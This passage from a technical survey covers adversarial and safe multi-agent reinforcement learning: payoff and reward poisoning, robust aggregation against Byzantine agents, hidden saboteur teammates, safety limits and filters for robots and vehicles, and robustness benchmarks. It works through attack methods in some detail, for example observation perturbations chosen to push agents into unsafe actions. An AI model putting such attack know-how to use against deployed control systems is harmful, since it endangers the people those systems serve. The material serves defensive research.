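where $R$ is the payoff to the first player, who maximises it. (The paper prints the inequalities the other way round.) In matching pennies, an attacker who wants the row player to win can lower the recorded payoff for two heads from 1 to −0.9, and raise the payoff when row shows heads and column shows tails from −1 to −0.8. Always showing heads is then the only equilibrium, whatever the data say about two tails. In the real game, the column player loses 1 every round instead of breaking even. Because some outcomes don't matter, this attack works without complete data.

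An attacker who interferes while agents learn online may have less power. An attack is efficient if the total amount of tampering grows more slowly than the number of episodes, while the agents follow the target policy in all but a vanishing share of them. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that, for some games and target policies, no attack that changes only the agents' actions is efficient. The same is true of attacks that change only rewards, if the average rewards must stay between 0 and 1. Without that limit, an efficient reward attack always exists. Checking that rewards lie in their normal range therefore helps in some games, but the theorem does not show how many.

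### Learning from partly false data

A range check does little when the attacker can choose which records to falsify. Suppose the attacker can alter only four of the 400 chicken records and must keep rewards between 0 and 7. If 100 of the records are crashes, changing four rewards from 0 to 7 raises the average crash reward to 0.28, which is too little to matter. If only ten are crashes, the average rises to 2.8 and going straight becomes dominant, although 99% of the data are genuine. A learner that used the median crash reward would still estimate 0.

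*Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to games with many steps. The attacker inspects the data and replaces a fraction $\epsilon$ of the records with anything it likes. The expected rewards and transition probabilities are linear in $d$ known features of the state and joint action. The learner works backwards through the game. At each step, it uses outlier-resistant regression to make a low and a high estimate of every joint action's value. A bonus widens the gap between the estimates to cover sampling error and corruption. The learner then solves the one-shot game defined by each set of estimates, taking the first player's policy from the low estimates and the second player's from the high ones.

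Nika and colleagues prove that no method can remove the damage completely. Any learner may be left with an error of order $Hd\epsilon$, where $H$ is the number of steps and the error is the sum of what the two players could gain by deviating. More data doesn't reduce this error, because the attacker corrupts the same share of a larger dataset. The factor $d$ appears because the attacker can concentrate its changes. For example, if 25 joint actions are equally common in the data, an attacker who corrupts 1% of all records can falsify a quarter of the records for one of them.

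The table gives the error that remains with unlimited data, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The last column uses ten steps, five features and one false record in a thousand.

| Data that must cover the relevant play | What the attacker may change | Remaining error | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted data, covering all features well | Anything | $H^2d\epsilon$ | 0.5 |
| Corrupted data, covering an equilibrium and single-player deviations | Rewards and next states | $H^2d\epsilon$ | 0.5 |
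| Original data, covering the same | Anything | $H^2d^{3/2}\sqrt\epsilon$ | 35 |
| Original data, with an extra condition on the features | Anything | $H^2d^3\epsilon$ | 12.5 |

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the error in this example can't exceed 10, so the last two bounds are uninformative. The coverage conditions resemble those for uncorrupted but incomplete datasets, except that an attacker can remove coverage by replacing the records that provide it.

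The learner's bonus also depends on $\epsilon$, which an operator would rarely know. According to Nika and colleagues, a learner that isn't given $\epsilon$ can't be guaranteed to converge to an equilibrium unless the data cover everything uniformly. Suppose a joint action appears in five of 1,000 records. If the learner is told that at most one record is false, it can rely on at least four of the five being true. Without that limit, all five could be false.

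### Pooling the reports of many learners

Agents often explore separate copies of the same environment and send their data to a central server. *Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers this arrangement when a fraction $\alpha$ of the agents are Byzantine, meaning they may send arbitrary data. Because the copies are separate, a hostile agent can do harm only through the data it sends.

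Suppose five agents estimate the reward for an action. Four honest agents report 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, and a hostile one reports 50. The mean is 10.8, but the median is 1.0. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest reports before averaging, gives 1.03. The table shows what happens when more of the five agents report 50.

| Reports | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 50 | 10.8 | 1.03 | 1.0 |
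| 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 50, 50 | 20.6 | 17.4 | 1.1 |
| 1.0, 1.1, 50, 50, 50 | 30.4 | 33.7 | 50 |

A trimmed mean tolerates only as many false reports as it drops from each end. The median works as long as fewer than half of the reports are false. No rule that uses only the reports can do better in general, because if two equal groups each agree among themselves, nothing in the reports shows which group is honest.

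A careful attacker would report something less conspicuous than 50. If a fifth of a large group of agents report slightly too high a value, the median moves to the 62.5th percentile of the honest reports. When each honest report averages $n$ observations with standard deviation $\sigma$, the error is about $0.32\,\sigma/\sqrt n$. For a reward that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, this is 0.016 with 100 observations per agent and 0.0016 with 10,000. If the hostile share stays the same, adding agents doesn't reduce the error, but collecting more observations per honest agent does. This is an advantage over a dataset without senders' names, where an attacker who controls a fixed share of the records causes an error that doesn't shrink with more data.

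*Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning* builds this kind of protection into two planning methods. Byzan-UCBVI sends agents to explore and uses optimistic value estimates, while Byzan-PEVI works from existing logs and uses pessimistic ones. Both use a robust estimation routine named Weighted-Clique. Agents' reports may rest on very different amounts of experience, which a simple median ignores. Weighting each report by the number of observations its sender claims is also unsafe, because a hostile agent could exaggerate that number.

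The median can also fail when agents explore unevenly. Suppose 20 of 100 agents are hostile, well below half, but only five honest agents have visited a certain state. If all 20 hostile agents claim to have visited it too, they outnumber the honest agents four to one and can set the median for that state to any value they choose. A limit on the hostile share of the whole group therefore protects the estimates only for states that enough honest agents have visited.

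Agents can also send a server gradients, which are proposed changes to a shared policy network. If the server takes the median of each entry separately, it can discard useful information when honest agents have learned different things. If three honest agents propose $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, the median is $(0,0,0)$ and the network doesn't change.

### Opponents that respond to the learner

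An opponent in a shared environment can influence learning without lying, simply by reacting to what the learner does. The usual measure of a learner's progress is external regret, which compares its return with that of the best fixed policy against the opponent's actual behaviour. If the learner uses policy $\pi_t$ in episode $t$ and the opponent uses $\nu_t$, external regret over $T$ episodes is

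$$\max_\pi \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[V^{\pi,\nu_t} - V^{\pi_t,\nu_t}\right].$$

This comparison assumes that the opponent would have behaved the same way against a different learner. Policy regret drops that assumption. Let $f_t$ be the opponent's rule for choosing its policy from the learner's policies so far. Policy regret is

$$\max_\pi \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[V^{\pi,f_t(\pi,\dots,\pi)} - V^{\pi_t,f_t(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_t)}\right].$$

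Suppose the column driver in chicken swerves until the row driver goes straight, and goes straight in every round after that. The row driver goes straight in the first round, earning 7, and then swerves for the other 99 rounds at 2 each, for a total of 205. Always swerving against the same column moves would have earned 204, and always going straight would have earned 7, so the row driver has no external regret. But if the row driver had always swerved, the column driver would have too, and the row driver would have earned 600. Its policy regret is therefore 600 − 205 = 395.

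No learner can avoid large policy regret against every such opponent. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) proves this with an opponent that reacts only to the first episode. Let $\pi^1$ be the policy the learner is most likely to try first, and $p$ the probability that it does. If the learner starts with $\pi^1$, the opponent plays a damaging policy forever. Otherwise, it plays a milder one. The learner knows nothing before the first episode, so with probability $p$ it makes a mistake it can never undo. Its expected policy regret grows in proportion to $pT$, although its external regret is zero.

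This result is weak for a learner that chooses its first policy at random from a million, since $p$ is then one in a million. But if the opponent is instead mild only when the learner starts with its least likely policy, a learner with at least two policies makes the permanent mistake at least half the time.

Learning becomes possible if the opponent always applies the same rule and reacts only to the last few episodes. The learner can then use one policy until the opponent's response settles, measure the return, and move on to the next policy. This works when there are few policies to test. But with 100 states, ten steps and five actions, there are $5^{1000}$ deterministic policies, and an opponent could reward just one of them, which the learner would have to find by trial and error. Learning in large games therefore requires a further condition, such as the opponent responding similarly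 to similar policies, so that testing one policy gives information about many others.

### A hidden hostile teammate

Robust aggregation can't protect a team from a member who sabotages the task itself, because the reports the server receives accurately describe real damage. Sun and Wang study this problem in the setting described earlier, where a planner announces a joint action and hidden Byzantine agents may replace their part of it. In their August 2026 paper, they also analyze how well a planner can learn over $K$ episodes.

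They measure this by security regret. Let $W(\pi)$ be the return that a team policy guarantees against every possible sabotage, $v^\star$ the highest such guarantee, and $m_k$ the expected return of policy $\pi_k$ under the sabotage that actually takes place in episode $k$. Security regret then has two parts:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[v^\star - W(\pi_k)\right] = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[v^\star - m_k\right] + D_K, \qquad D_K = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[m_k - W(\pi_k)\right].$$

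The response gap $D_K$ is the total harm that the hostile agents could have done but didn't. If they always do their worst, $D_K$ is zero and the planner can learn from the damage. If they behave well during learning, like the second robot in the earlier example, $D_K$ can grow with every episode. Sun and Wang prove that the expected security regret can then be at least $K/2$, even if the planner knows which agent is compromised.

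Their algorithm repeats these steps in every episode:

1. It builds a predictor that gives, for any team policy, the probabilities of the rewards and next states.
2. It keeps the candidate models that have stayed close enough to its past predictions. Each candidate recommends an action in every state and specifies a value that this action guarantees.
3. A decision routine chooses a probability for each team policy, balancing a high predicted return against the chance to rule out candidates.
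4. The team draws a policy, plays the episode and records the rewards and states.
5. The algorithm updates a simulated betting market. Each bettor represents one way in which the predictor could be wrong, and bettors who turn out to be right have more influence on the next predictor.

The algorithm does not identify the hostile agents or infer their actions. It adapts a method by Appel and Kosoy (2025), whose predictor needs separate checks for each state. Sun and Wang use one check for all the states at a given step, which lowers the regret bound by a factor of $\sqrt S$, which is ten for a game with 100 states.

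The expected security regret is at most

$$\min\left\{HK,\ 114\,H^2S\sqrt{AK\Lambda} + \mathbb E[D_K]\right\},$$

where $A$ is the number of joint actions and $\Lambda$ is a logarithmic factor. When the attackers always do their worst, the average shortfall per episode therefore falls towards zero. If designers supply their own attacker during training, and it comes within 0.05 of the worst possible damage in every episode, the average shortfall eventually falls to 0.05 or less.

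An earlier method by Tian and colleagues (2021) also handles hidden opponent actions, but its regret bound grows as $K^{2/3}$ instead of $\sqrt K$. Liu, Luo, Zhang and Ratliff (2026) obtain $\sqrt K$ when the opponent never changes. However, Sun and Wang point out that low regret against such an opponent does not show that the team is secure.

The new bound is far from practical. With two agents, five actions each, 100 states and ten steps, $\Lambda$ is about 200, and the bound improves on the trivial limit $HK$ only after about 66 trillion episodes. The theorem also assumes that the decision routine in step 3 finds a nearly optimal answer, but Sun and Wang give no efficient way to compute one. They report no experiments, so the algorithm's performance on even a small game is unknown.

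## Can safety limits hold under model error and attack?

The defences described so far mostly protect a team's return. A wrong simulator, false sensor readings or a hostile teammate can also cause the team to break safety limits, such as a limit on collisions. How well a limit holds depends partly on whether it restricts an average or forbids certain states.

### Average limits and bans

The constrained Markov game, introduced earlier, limits each agent's expected total cost. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) defines an agent's cost as a function of the state and its own action, so other agents can raise that cost only by changing later states. For example, a car that crosses on a red light may endanger nobody at that moment, but the traffic it holds up can cause an accident later.

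A limit on expected cost lets the team trade safety for reward. Suppose a fast route has a reward of 10 and a cost of 1, a slow route has a reward of 6 and no cost, and the limit is 0.25. The best policy takes the fast route in a quarter of runs, for an average reward of 7. This meets the limit exactly, even though each fast-route run incurs the full cost of 1.

Discounting can hide harm too. With a discount factor of 0.9, a collision with a cost of 1 at step 50 adds only about 0.005 to the expected total, so a policy that crashes at step 50 in every run would satisfy a limit of 0.05.

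A ban on entering a state rules out both of these policies. It amounts to a limit of zero on the expected number of visits, but a learner can't confirm from experience alone that it has met such a limit. After 1,000 runs without a collision, the true collision rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence.

### Learning under an average limit

Gu and colleagues proposed two algorithms for cooperative teams. MAPPO-Lagrangian extends MAPPO by putting a price $\lambda$ on each cost. With one cost $J_C$ and a limit $c$, the agents maximise $J - \lambda(J_C - c)$, where $J$ is the expected reward, and the price follows the rule

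$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - c)\},$$

where $\eta$ sets how fast it changes. The price rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

In the example with two routes, the fast route is better when $\lambda$ is below 4, and the slow one is better when it is above 4. As the policy switches between them, $\lambda$ may hover around 4. The fast route exceeds the limit by 0.75 and the slow one stays 0.25 below it, so $\lambda$ stays level if the agents take the fast route in a quarter of the updates. The average over training then meets the limit, but the operator deploys the last policy, which may exceed it.

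MACPO builds the limits into each update instead. The agents update one after another, and each takes into account the changes that the agents before it have made. This works because the advantage of a joint action, which is how much better it is than the team's usual behaviour, splits into a sum:

$$A_\pi(s,\mathbf a) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} A_\pi^{j}\big(s,\, a_1,\dots,a_{j-1},\, a_j\big).$$

The $j$-th term is the gain from agent $j$'s action, given the actions of the agents before it. Suppose two robots wait on opposite sides of a narrow doorway. If one goes through, the team gains 3, but if both go, it loses 10. If the robots update at the same time, both may go, each expecting the team to gain 3. If they update in turn, the second robot compares 3 with −10 and stays where it is.

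Each agent also has to keep an estimate of its own cost below the limit. The estimate ignores how the other agents' new policies change the states the team visits, but Gu and colleagues prove that the resulting error is at most

$$\frac{4\gamma\, \max|A_C|}{(1-\gamma)^2} \sum_{h=1}^{n} D^{\max}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_h, \pi_h'\big),$$

where $A_C$ is the advantage measured in cost and $D^{\max}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the largest Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, over all states, between an agent's old policy $\pi_h$ and its new one $\pi_h'$. If every agent changes its policy only slightly, each can therefore look after its own costs.

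From this, they prove that every update keeps the policy within the limits and never lowers the reward. The theorem requires a safe starting policy, exact values and very small updates. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a largest cost advantage of 1, the factor in front of the sum is 39,600, so even a total change of 0.001 could add about 40 to the expected cost. Measuring the divergence in every state can also be intractable. MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian therefore approximate the theorem's algorithm, and the proof doesn't cover the approximations.

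In the original experiments with simulated robots, Gu and colleagues reported that both methods consistently met the limits and earned rewards comparable to those of the baselines.

Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved how fast a learner can approach both goals in an unknown environment. They study two players with opposed interests and a shared limit on their combined cost. If the players have $X$ and $Y$ states, $A$ and $B$ actions, and $L$ steps per episode, both the regret and the total violation over $T$ episodes are at most of order

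$$(X+Y)\,L\sqrt{T(A+B)}.$$

With 100 states, five actions per player and ten steps per episode, the average violation falls below 0.1 after about four billion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

The setting is narrow. Neither player's actions affect the other's state, so it excludes two vehicles that can block each other. The costs must vary randomly around fixed averages, and some joint policy must keep the cost strictly below the limit. The violation is also summed over episodes, with safe episodes cancelling unsafe ones. If the limit is 1 and the cost alternates between 2 and 0, the total violation after an even number of episodes is zero.

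### Taking the worst case over costs too

A policy can meet its safety limit in the simulator but exceed it in the real world. Suppose the simulated chance of a collision is 0.1% per step. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one collision is 9.5%, which is within a limit of 10%. If the real chance is 0.2% per step, the chance over 100 steps rises to 18%.

A robust constrained formulation applies the uncertainty set $\mathcal P$ to costs as well as rewards:

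$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P \in \mathcal P} J^{P}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{P \in \mathcal P} J_C^{i,P}(\pi) \le c^i \quad \text{for every agent } i.$$

If the real model lies in the uncertainty set and every agent follows $\pi$, the limits hold. Russel, Benosman and Van Baar (2020) proposed a similar combination of safety limits and robustness to model error for a single agent, with a Lagrange multiplier on the safety constraint as in MAPPO-Lagrangian.

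The model that gives the lowest reward may not be the one that gives the highest cost. For example, a robot may arrive later on a slippery floor but hit things harder on a floor with good grip. This makes it risky to subtract a weighted cost from the reward and run an ordinary robust method on the result. Suppose one model gives a reward of 8 and no cost, another gives a reward of 10 and a cost of 1, and the cost has a weight of 4. The combined score is 8 in the first model and 6 in the second, so the worst combined score is 6. Taking the worst reward (8) and the worst cost (1) separately gives a score of 4. The learner therefore needs separate worst-case values for reward and cost.

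The choice of uncertainty set can also make the limit impossible to meet, because the added risk that the set allows at each step compounds. With a total variation (TV) radius of 0.01, the worst-case chance of a collision over 100 steps is at least 63%, whatever the agents do. A limit of 10% would require a radius of about 0.001 or less. A KL set avoids this problem only by excluding collisions that never happen in the simulator.

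### Filters that correct unsafe actions

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, note that methods based on average limits can do well in tests but don't formally guarantee that the learned policy is safe. A safety filter leaves the policy unchanged and checks every action before the agent takes it. Some filters remove unsafe actions from the agent's options. A shield replaces an unsafe action with one that designers have verified, such as full braking. Other filters make the smallest change to the action that makes it safe.

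Filters of this last kind often use a control barrier function, a margin $h$ that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. It could be the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a minimum clearance. The filter picks the permitted action closest to the proposed one that satisfies

$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(s_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. If the margin is 10 and $\alpha$ is 0.2, the next margin must be at least 8, the one after that at least 6.4, and so on. The margin can shrink towards zero but never becomes negative.

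This guarantee relies on an accurate prediction of the next state. If the real margin can be 1 lower than predicted, then when the filter plans for 8, the real margin may be 7, then 4.6, 2.7 and 1.1, and fall below zero at the fifth step. To keep the real margin at 8 or more, the filter has to plan for 9. At a margin of 3, it has to plan for 3.4, which means moving away from the obstacle. The robot has to move away at any margin below 5, so in a narrow aisle it may have no permitted action.

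Designers can instead keep the ordinary condition and add a fixed buffer. Errors of at most 1 per step can't push the margin below $-1/\alpha$, or −5, because the condition requires the robot to recover part of any shortfall. An extra clearance of 5 is therefore enough, however long the robot runs.

### When no permitted action is left

Even with a perfect model, a filter that looks only one step ahead can intervene too late. Suppose a car approaches a stopped car at 10 metres per second, with $\alpha = 0.2$ and ten decisions per second. The car covers 1 metre per step, so the condition doesn't require it to brake until the margin is down to 5 metres. But at its maximum deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 8.3 metres to stop. It soon reaches a state where even full braking violates the condition, so the filter has no safe action to choose.

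*Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) solves this problem with a backup plan in which every vehicle brakes to a stop along its route. Its method, BH-CBF, predicts this manoeuvre at every step and takes the smallest margin along the way as $B$. It then applies the barrier condition to $B$ instead of the current margin. At a distance of 20 metres, the car in the example would stop 11.7 metres short of the other one, so $B$ is 11.7. The filter slows the car well before braking becomes urgent.

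If all the vehicles start to brake, they carry out the manoeuvre the filter has just checked, and $B$ doesn't fall. Full braking is therefore always permitted, as long as the vehicles start from a state where it is safe. This property is called recursive feasibility.

Each vehicle runs its own filter after a single broadcast of everyone's state and route. Two vehicles that each take a safe action may still collide if both use up the same gap. The method therefore measures both vehicles' deviations from their backup plans along a common direction and divides the room between them, giving a larger share to the vehicle that is approaching the other. The vehicles don't need to exchange their intended actions.

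Xu and colleagues tested the filter on simulated maps of a real roundabout and a real intersection. The policies they used came from early in training and often caused collisions. The certified set in the table contains the states from which the backup plan is safe.

| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs that left the certified set (of 60) | Switches to the backup per 1,000 vehicle-steps | Vehicles reaching their exit per second |
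|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 | – | 0.87 |
| One-step condition with BH-CBF's margins | 0.61 | 60 | – | 0.91 |
| Best earlier one-step filter | 0.25 | 60 | – | 1.12 |
| Backup plan with a fixed horizon | 0 | 14 | 3.3 | 1.19 |
| Shield that switches to the backup | 0 | 0 | 65.7 | 1.18 |
| BH-CBF | 0 | 0 | 3.3 | 1.20 |

When a one-step filter was used, every collision followed a step at which the filter's optimisation had no solution. The shield was as safe as BH-CBF and almost as efficient, but it switched to the backup about twenty times as often.

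The filter also made training safer. Xu and colleagues kept it on while retraining the policies and penalised each correction, and no collisions occurred in 20 training runs. Without the filter, the retrained policies caused 0.04 collisions per kilometre, down from 0.89 before retraining.

They then replaced 1,264 recorded human drivers at the roundabout with filtered policies. No vehicle collided, and the median travel time fell from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds, mostly because the policies entered smaller gaps. Human drivers were as likely to enter as to wait when a circulating vehicle was 3.9 seconds away. For the policies, that time was 1.4 seconds. The policies controlled every vehicle, so the test doesn't show how they would cope among human drivers. The recordings also excluded traffic with pedestrians and cyclists. The rides were much jerkier than those of the human drivers.

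The proof assumes an exact model of the vehicles and reliable communication without delay. It also covers only the moments when the filter acts, ten times per second. At 50 kilometres per hour, a vehicle travels 1.4 metres between these moments, far more than the required clearance of 10 centimetres between vehicles. Stopping from that speed takes about 24 steps, so a prediction that drifts by 1 centimetre per step would be off by about 24 centimetres when the vehicle stops, which also exceeds the clearance.

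A car can brake as a backup, but a quadrotor in the middle of a loop can't simply stop. Yun and colleagues let a single agent learn its backup policy, which steers it to a small region where engineers have verified that a simple controller is safe. The safety filter simulates this policy from the current state and relies on it only if the agent reaches the region safely, so nobody has to verify the neural network. The method kept a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables safe in all tests, but it assumes that the dynamics are known and not random.

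### Training a policy to work without its filter

A filter that handles the whole team at once becomes slower as the team grows. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) therefore uses one only during training. With three agents and four obstacles, a policy trained with soft actor-critic, a standard learning method, collided in 98% of episodes once the filter was removed.

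The filter had hidden the consequences of unsafe proposals. If a robot proposes to drive towards a wall at 3, 5 or 10 metres per second and the filter always reduces the speed to 2, all three proposals earn the same reward, so training does not discourage the worst one. The filter also kept the robots away from near-collisions, so the data contained no examples of how to escape from one.

Gadipudi and colleagues made two changes. The policy learns only from the actions that the robots carried out, after correction. The program also generates artificial states in which robots are about to collide, uses the filter to find the right action, and trains the policy to imitate it.

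They prove that small imitation errors don't build up when an agent controls its velocity directly. If the policy never lets the margin shrink faster than the condition allows by more than $\bar\nu$, then

$$h(s_t) \ge -\frac{\bar\nu}{\alpha} \quad \text{at every step } t,$$

where $\alpha$ is now a rate per second. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\bar\nu = 0.1$ metres per second, the robot can intrude on its safety margin by at most 5 centimetres. This is the same reasoning as for the fixed buffer, with the policy's mistakes in place of the model's.

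$\bar\nu$ is hard to know in advance, so they also bound the probability of a collision using the average squared error in training. This bound includes a factor for how much more often the deployed robots visit a state than it appeared in training. If the factor is 10 and the typical error is a tenth of what would exhaust the margin, the bound is 10% per step for each obstacle, so after ten steps it reaches 100% and is uninformative.

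The test results were much better than the bound. Policies that used only local sensing had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes, spread over six settings with one or three agents. With 300 episodes per setting, the true collision rate in any one setting could still be about 1%. Policies trained with CBF-RL, an earlier method that also removes the filter after training, collided in up to 44% of episodes. The new policies also had no collisions in teams of up to eight agents, although they were trained in teams of three. With twenty agents in random layouts, 3.3% of episodes included a collision.

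Learning from rewards made the policies more effective but could make them less safe in larger teams. In a harder test with 16 agents, those trained with the full method collided in 7% of episodes, compared with 2% for those trained only to imitate the filter. Almost all the agents trained with the full method reached their goals, compared with 93% for imitation alone. The policies flew up to five small drones at once, and in 17 of 18 flights every drone reached its goal without contact.

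### Attacks that raise the cost

Neither MACPO nor MAPPO-Lagrangian checks an action before the agent takes it, so a false observation can lead directly to an unsafe one. The attack by Zhu and colleagues, mentioned earlier, exploits this. The attacker knows the true state and the team's networks and compromises a few agents at random. The attack works in two stages:

1. The attacker looks for actions of the compromised agents that would lead to a high safety cost even if the other agents respond in the way that reduces the cost most.
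2. It then looks for small changes to the compromised agents' observations that make their policies choose those actions.

The first stage matters because honest teammates can compensate. If one robot drifts towards another, the second may move aside, and an attack that doesn't account for this loses much of its effect. Another version chooses actions by predicted reward instead of predicted cost. It can also raise the cost, because unsafe actions often earn more reward.

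The table shows average rewards and costs in a simulated robot-hand task with three of six agents compromised. The attack is the version that targets cost. WCMASAC and HASAC-Lag are newer safe learning methods.

| Training method | No attack: reward | Cost | Random noise: reward | Cost | Attack: reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 526 | 66.1 | 497 | 128.8 | 538 | 129.8 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 619 | 0.0 | 597 | 0.0 | 627 | 21.4 |
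| WCMASAC | 633 | 7.2 | 610 | 8.1 | 635 | 26.3 |
| HASAC-Lag | 543 | 26.9 | 502 | 46.9 | 552 | 46.8 |

The attack raised the cost for every method and slightly raised the reward. But random noise of the same size raised the cost just as much for MACPO and HASAC-Lag, so a faulty sensor could do similar damage to teams trained with either method without an attacker. Unlike the attack, noise lowered the reward, by 3% to 8%, which might alert an operator who monitors only the reward.

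Zhu and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the extra cost that grows with the square of the number of compromised agents, $m$:

$$2m^2\,\epsilon\, L\, c_{\text{ind}}\left(p_{\text{unsafe}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest change to an observation, $L$ measures how sharply the policies react to such changes, $c_{\text{ind}}$ limits how much one agent can affect the cost, and $p_{\text{unsafe}}$ is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state next. The bound covers an attack on a single step and grows with the square of the number of compromised agents. Going from one compromised agent to three multiplies it by nine, but in the experiment the extra cost for MACPO rose only from 40 to 64. The bound is therefore not evidence that the actual damage grows with the square.

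The attack requires both the policy and critic networks, and computing it took about 0.6 seconds per step in tests with up to four compromised agents. That would be too slow for vehicles that make ten decisions per second, unless the attacker has faster hardware.

Zhu and colleagues suggest defending against attacks by comparing the predicted cost with the observed cost, and by training the policies to react less sharply to small changes in their observations. Their main experiments test neither defence. The comparison would also need a trustworthy cost measurement, because an attacker who controls the sensors used for it could hide the violations.

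### What a hostile agent can still break

Filters protect against false observations better than average limits do, if they receive reliable state information. BH-CBF's guarantee holds whatever actions the policy proposes, so an attack that misleads only the policy could make the vehicle slow but not unsafe. If the attacker can also shift the margin that the filter measures by a limited amount, designers can plan for this as they would for a model error. An attacker who can hide a vehicle from the filter can cause an error that has no such limit.

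A hostile agent can act outside any such range. MACPO's cost bound, for example, includes the change in every agent's policy. If a hostile agent takes an action that its trained policy never takes, the KL divergence is infinite and the bound gives no protection. In the game of Ding and colleagues, one player can exceed the whole shared allowance alone, and the other player cannot prevent it.

Ding and colleagues cite a result by Mannor and colleagues (2009) that if the constraints change adversarially, no learner can keep both regret and constraint violation growing more slowly than the number of episodes. This holds even if the opponent's policy never changes.

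BH-CBF guarantees that vehicles won't collide with each other only if every vehicle reports its state and route truthfully and follows its filter. The small gaps that save time at the roundabout depend on this cooperation. A car may enter a gap because its filter has calculated that the circulating car can brake in time, but a hostile driver could refuse to brake.

Only protection from fixed hazards remains, provided the vehicle's own model and measurements are accurate. A BH-CBF vehicle's lane-keeping depends only on its own actions, and the backup plan keeps it in its lane while it brakes. A hostile car can force it to stop but can make it leave the road only by hitting it. The obstacle and wall conditions of Gadipudi and colleagues also involve one agent each, but their trained policy only approximates the filter and may react badly to a neighbour unlike any in training.

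A filter can guarantee at most that its own vehicle will have stopped before a hostile vehicle hits it, because the hostile vehicle can still drive into a stationary one. Even this takes a lot of space. Two cooperative cars heading straight for each other at 10 metres per second can both stop in time if they are about 17 metres apart. If one may instead accelerate at 3 metres per second squared up to 50 kilometres per hour, they must start about 29 metres apart for the other to stop before they meet.

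## Does robustness to one disturbance carry over to another?

A delivery robot with a drifting sensor may also have a worn motor and a faulty neighbour. Most defences target one kind of disturbance, and a good result against false observations may be little evidence of robustness to faulty actions. Li and colleagues examined this in a 2025 study by exposing the same trained teams to all thirteen kinds of disturbance described earlier.

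### Three scores for each team

They trained teams with MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO that updates the agents one after another. The 18 tasks involve pairs of robot hands, quadrotor swarms, traffic control and voltage control in power grids. Each team trained without disturbances and then stayed fixed while the researchers measured three returns. Cooperation is the return without a disturbance. The other two are robustness and resilience, as defined earlier. Let $V^{\pi}(s)$ be the expected return from state $s$ without a disturbance, and $V^{\pi}_u(s)$ the expected return while disturbance $u$ is active. If $s_0$ is the starting state and $s_u$ is a state that the disturbance has left behind, then

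$$\text{robustness} = \mathbb E_u\big[V^{\pi}_u(s_0)\big], \qquad \text{resilience} = \mathbb E_u\big[V^{\pi}(s_u)\big].$$

Two pairs of simulated drones show the difference. One pair could not hold its position while an attacker altered its observations, but recovered well once the attack stopped. The other pair coped with extra obstacles, but when it started from a disrupted state close to its goal, it accelerated too hard and overshot. (The paper's appendix has the labels for these cases the wrong way round.)

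Each team has 27 scores, one for cooperation and thirteen each for robustness and resilience. The 34 training configurations, 18 tasks and five random seeds make 3,060 combinations. Scoring each combination 27 times gives 82,620 experiments, most of which are repeated evaluations of the same teams.

The score for changes in the environment is the hardest to interpret. It is the worst result from 50 random draws, although the definition of robustness uses an average. Some draws also change the reward, such as the penalty for drone collisions, so a team's score can fall even if its behavior stays the same.

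### Good cooperation helps less under severe disturbances

Teams that cooperated better were usually more robust to mild disturbances. This link weakened steadily as disturbances did more damage. The correlation between the damage and how much the link weakened was 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for resilience. These figures measure how consistently the link weakened, not how strong it was.

Some of this pattern would appear in almost any such study. Teams that never learned their task do badly with or without a disturbance, which makes the two scores correlate. If an attack makes nearly every team fail, the remaining differences are mostly noise, and the correlation disappears. Even so, a designer can't assume that the best team in an undisturbed simulator will also be the best under a serious attack.

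The algorithms also had different weaknesses. MADDPG was more robust to disturbed actions, probably because it adds noise to its actions throughout training. MAPPO and HAPPO were more robust to false observations. Li and colleagues attribute this to the two algorithms' centralized critics, but MADDPG has centralized critics too.

### Carrying over between kinds of disturbance

The researchers measured carry-over by correlating the teams' scores for every pair of disturbances. Scores correlated less when the two disturbances affected different targets (observations, actions or the environment) than when they affected the same one. They also correlated less when one disturbance affected a single agent and the other affected all of them. A team that withstands slight action noise on every agent may therefore fail when one agent receives badly distorted observations.

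The paper's tests show that correlations between these categories are lower, but not that the categories are "uncorrelated", as the paper says. From the reported statistics, the category of disturbance explains about 11% of the variation among the correlations for robustness and 16% for resilience, while the number of affected agents explains about 3% and 5%. The tests also seem to count every pair of disturbances twice. If each pair were counted once, the difference between categories would still be statistically significant, but the difference between one agent and all agents probably would not.

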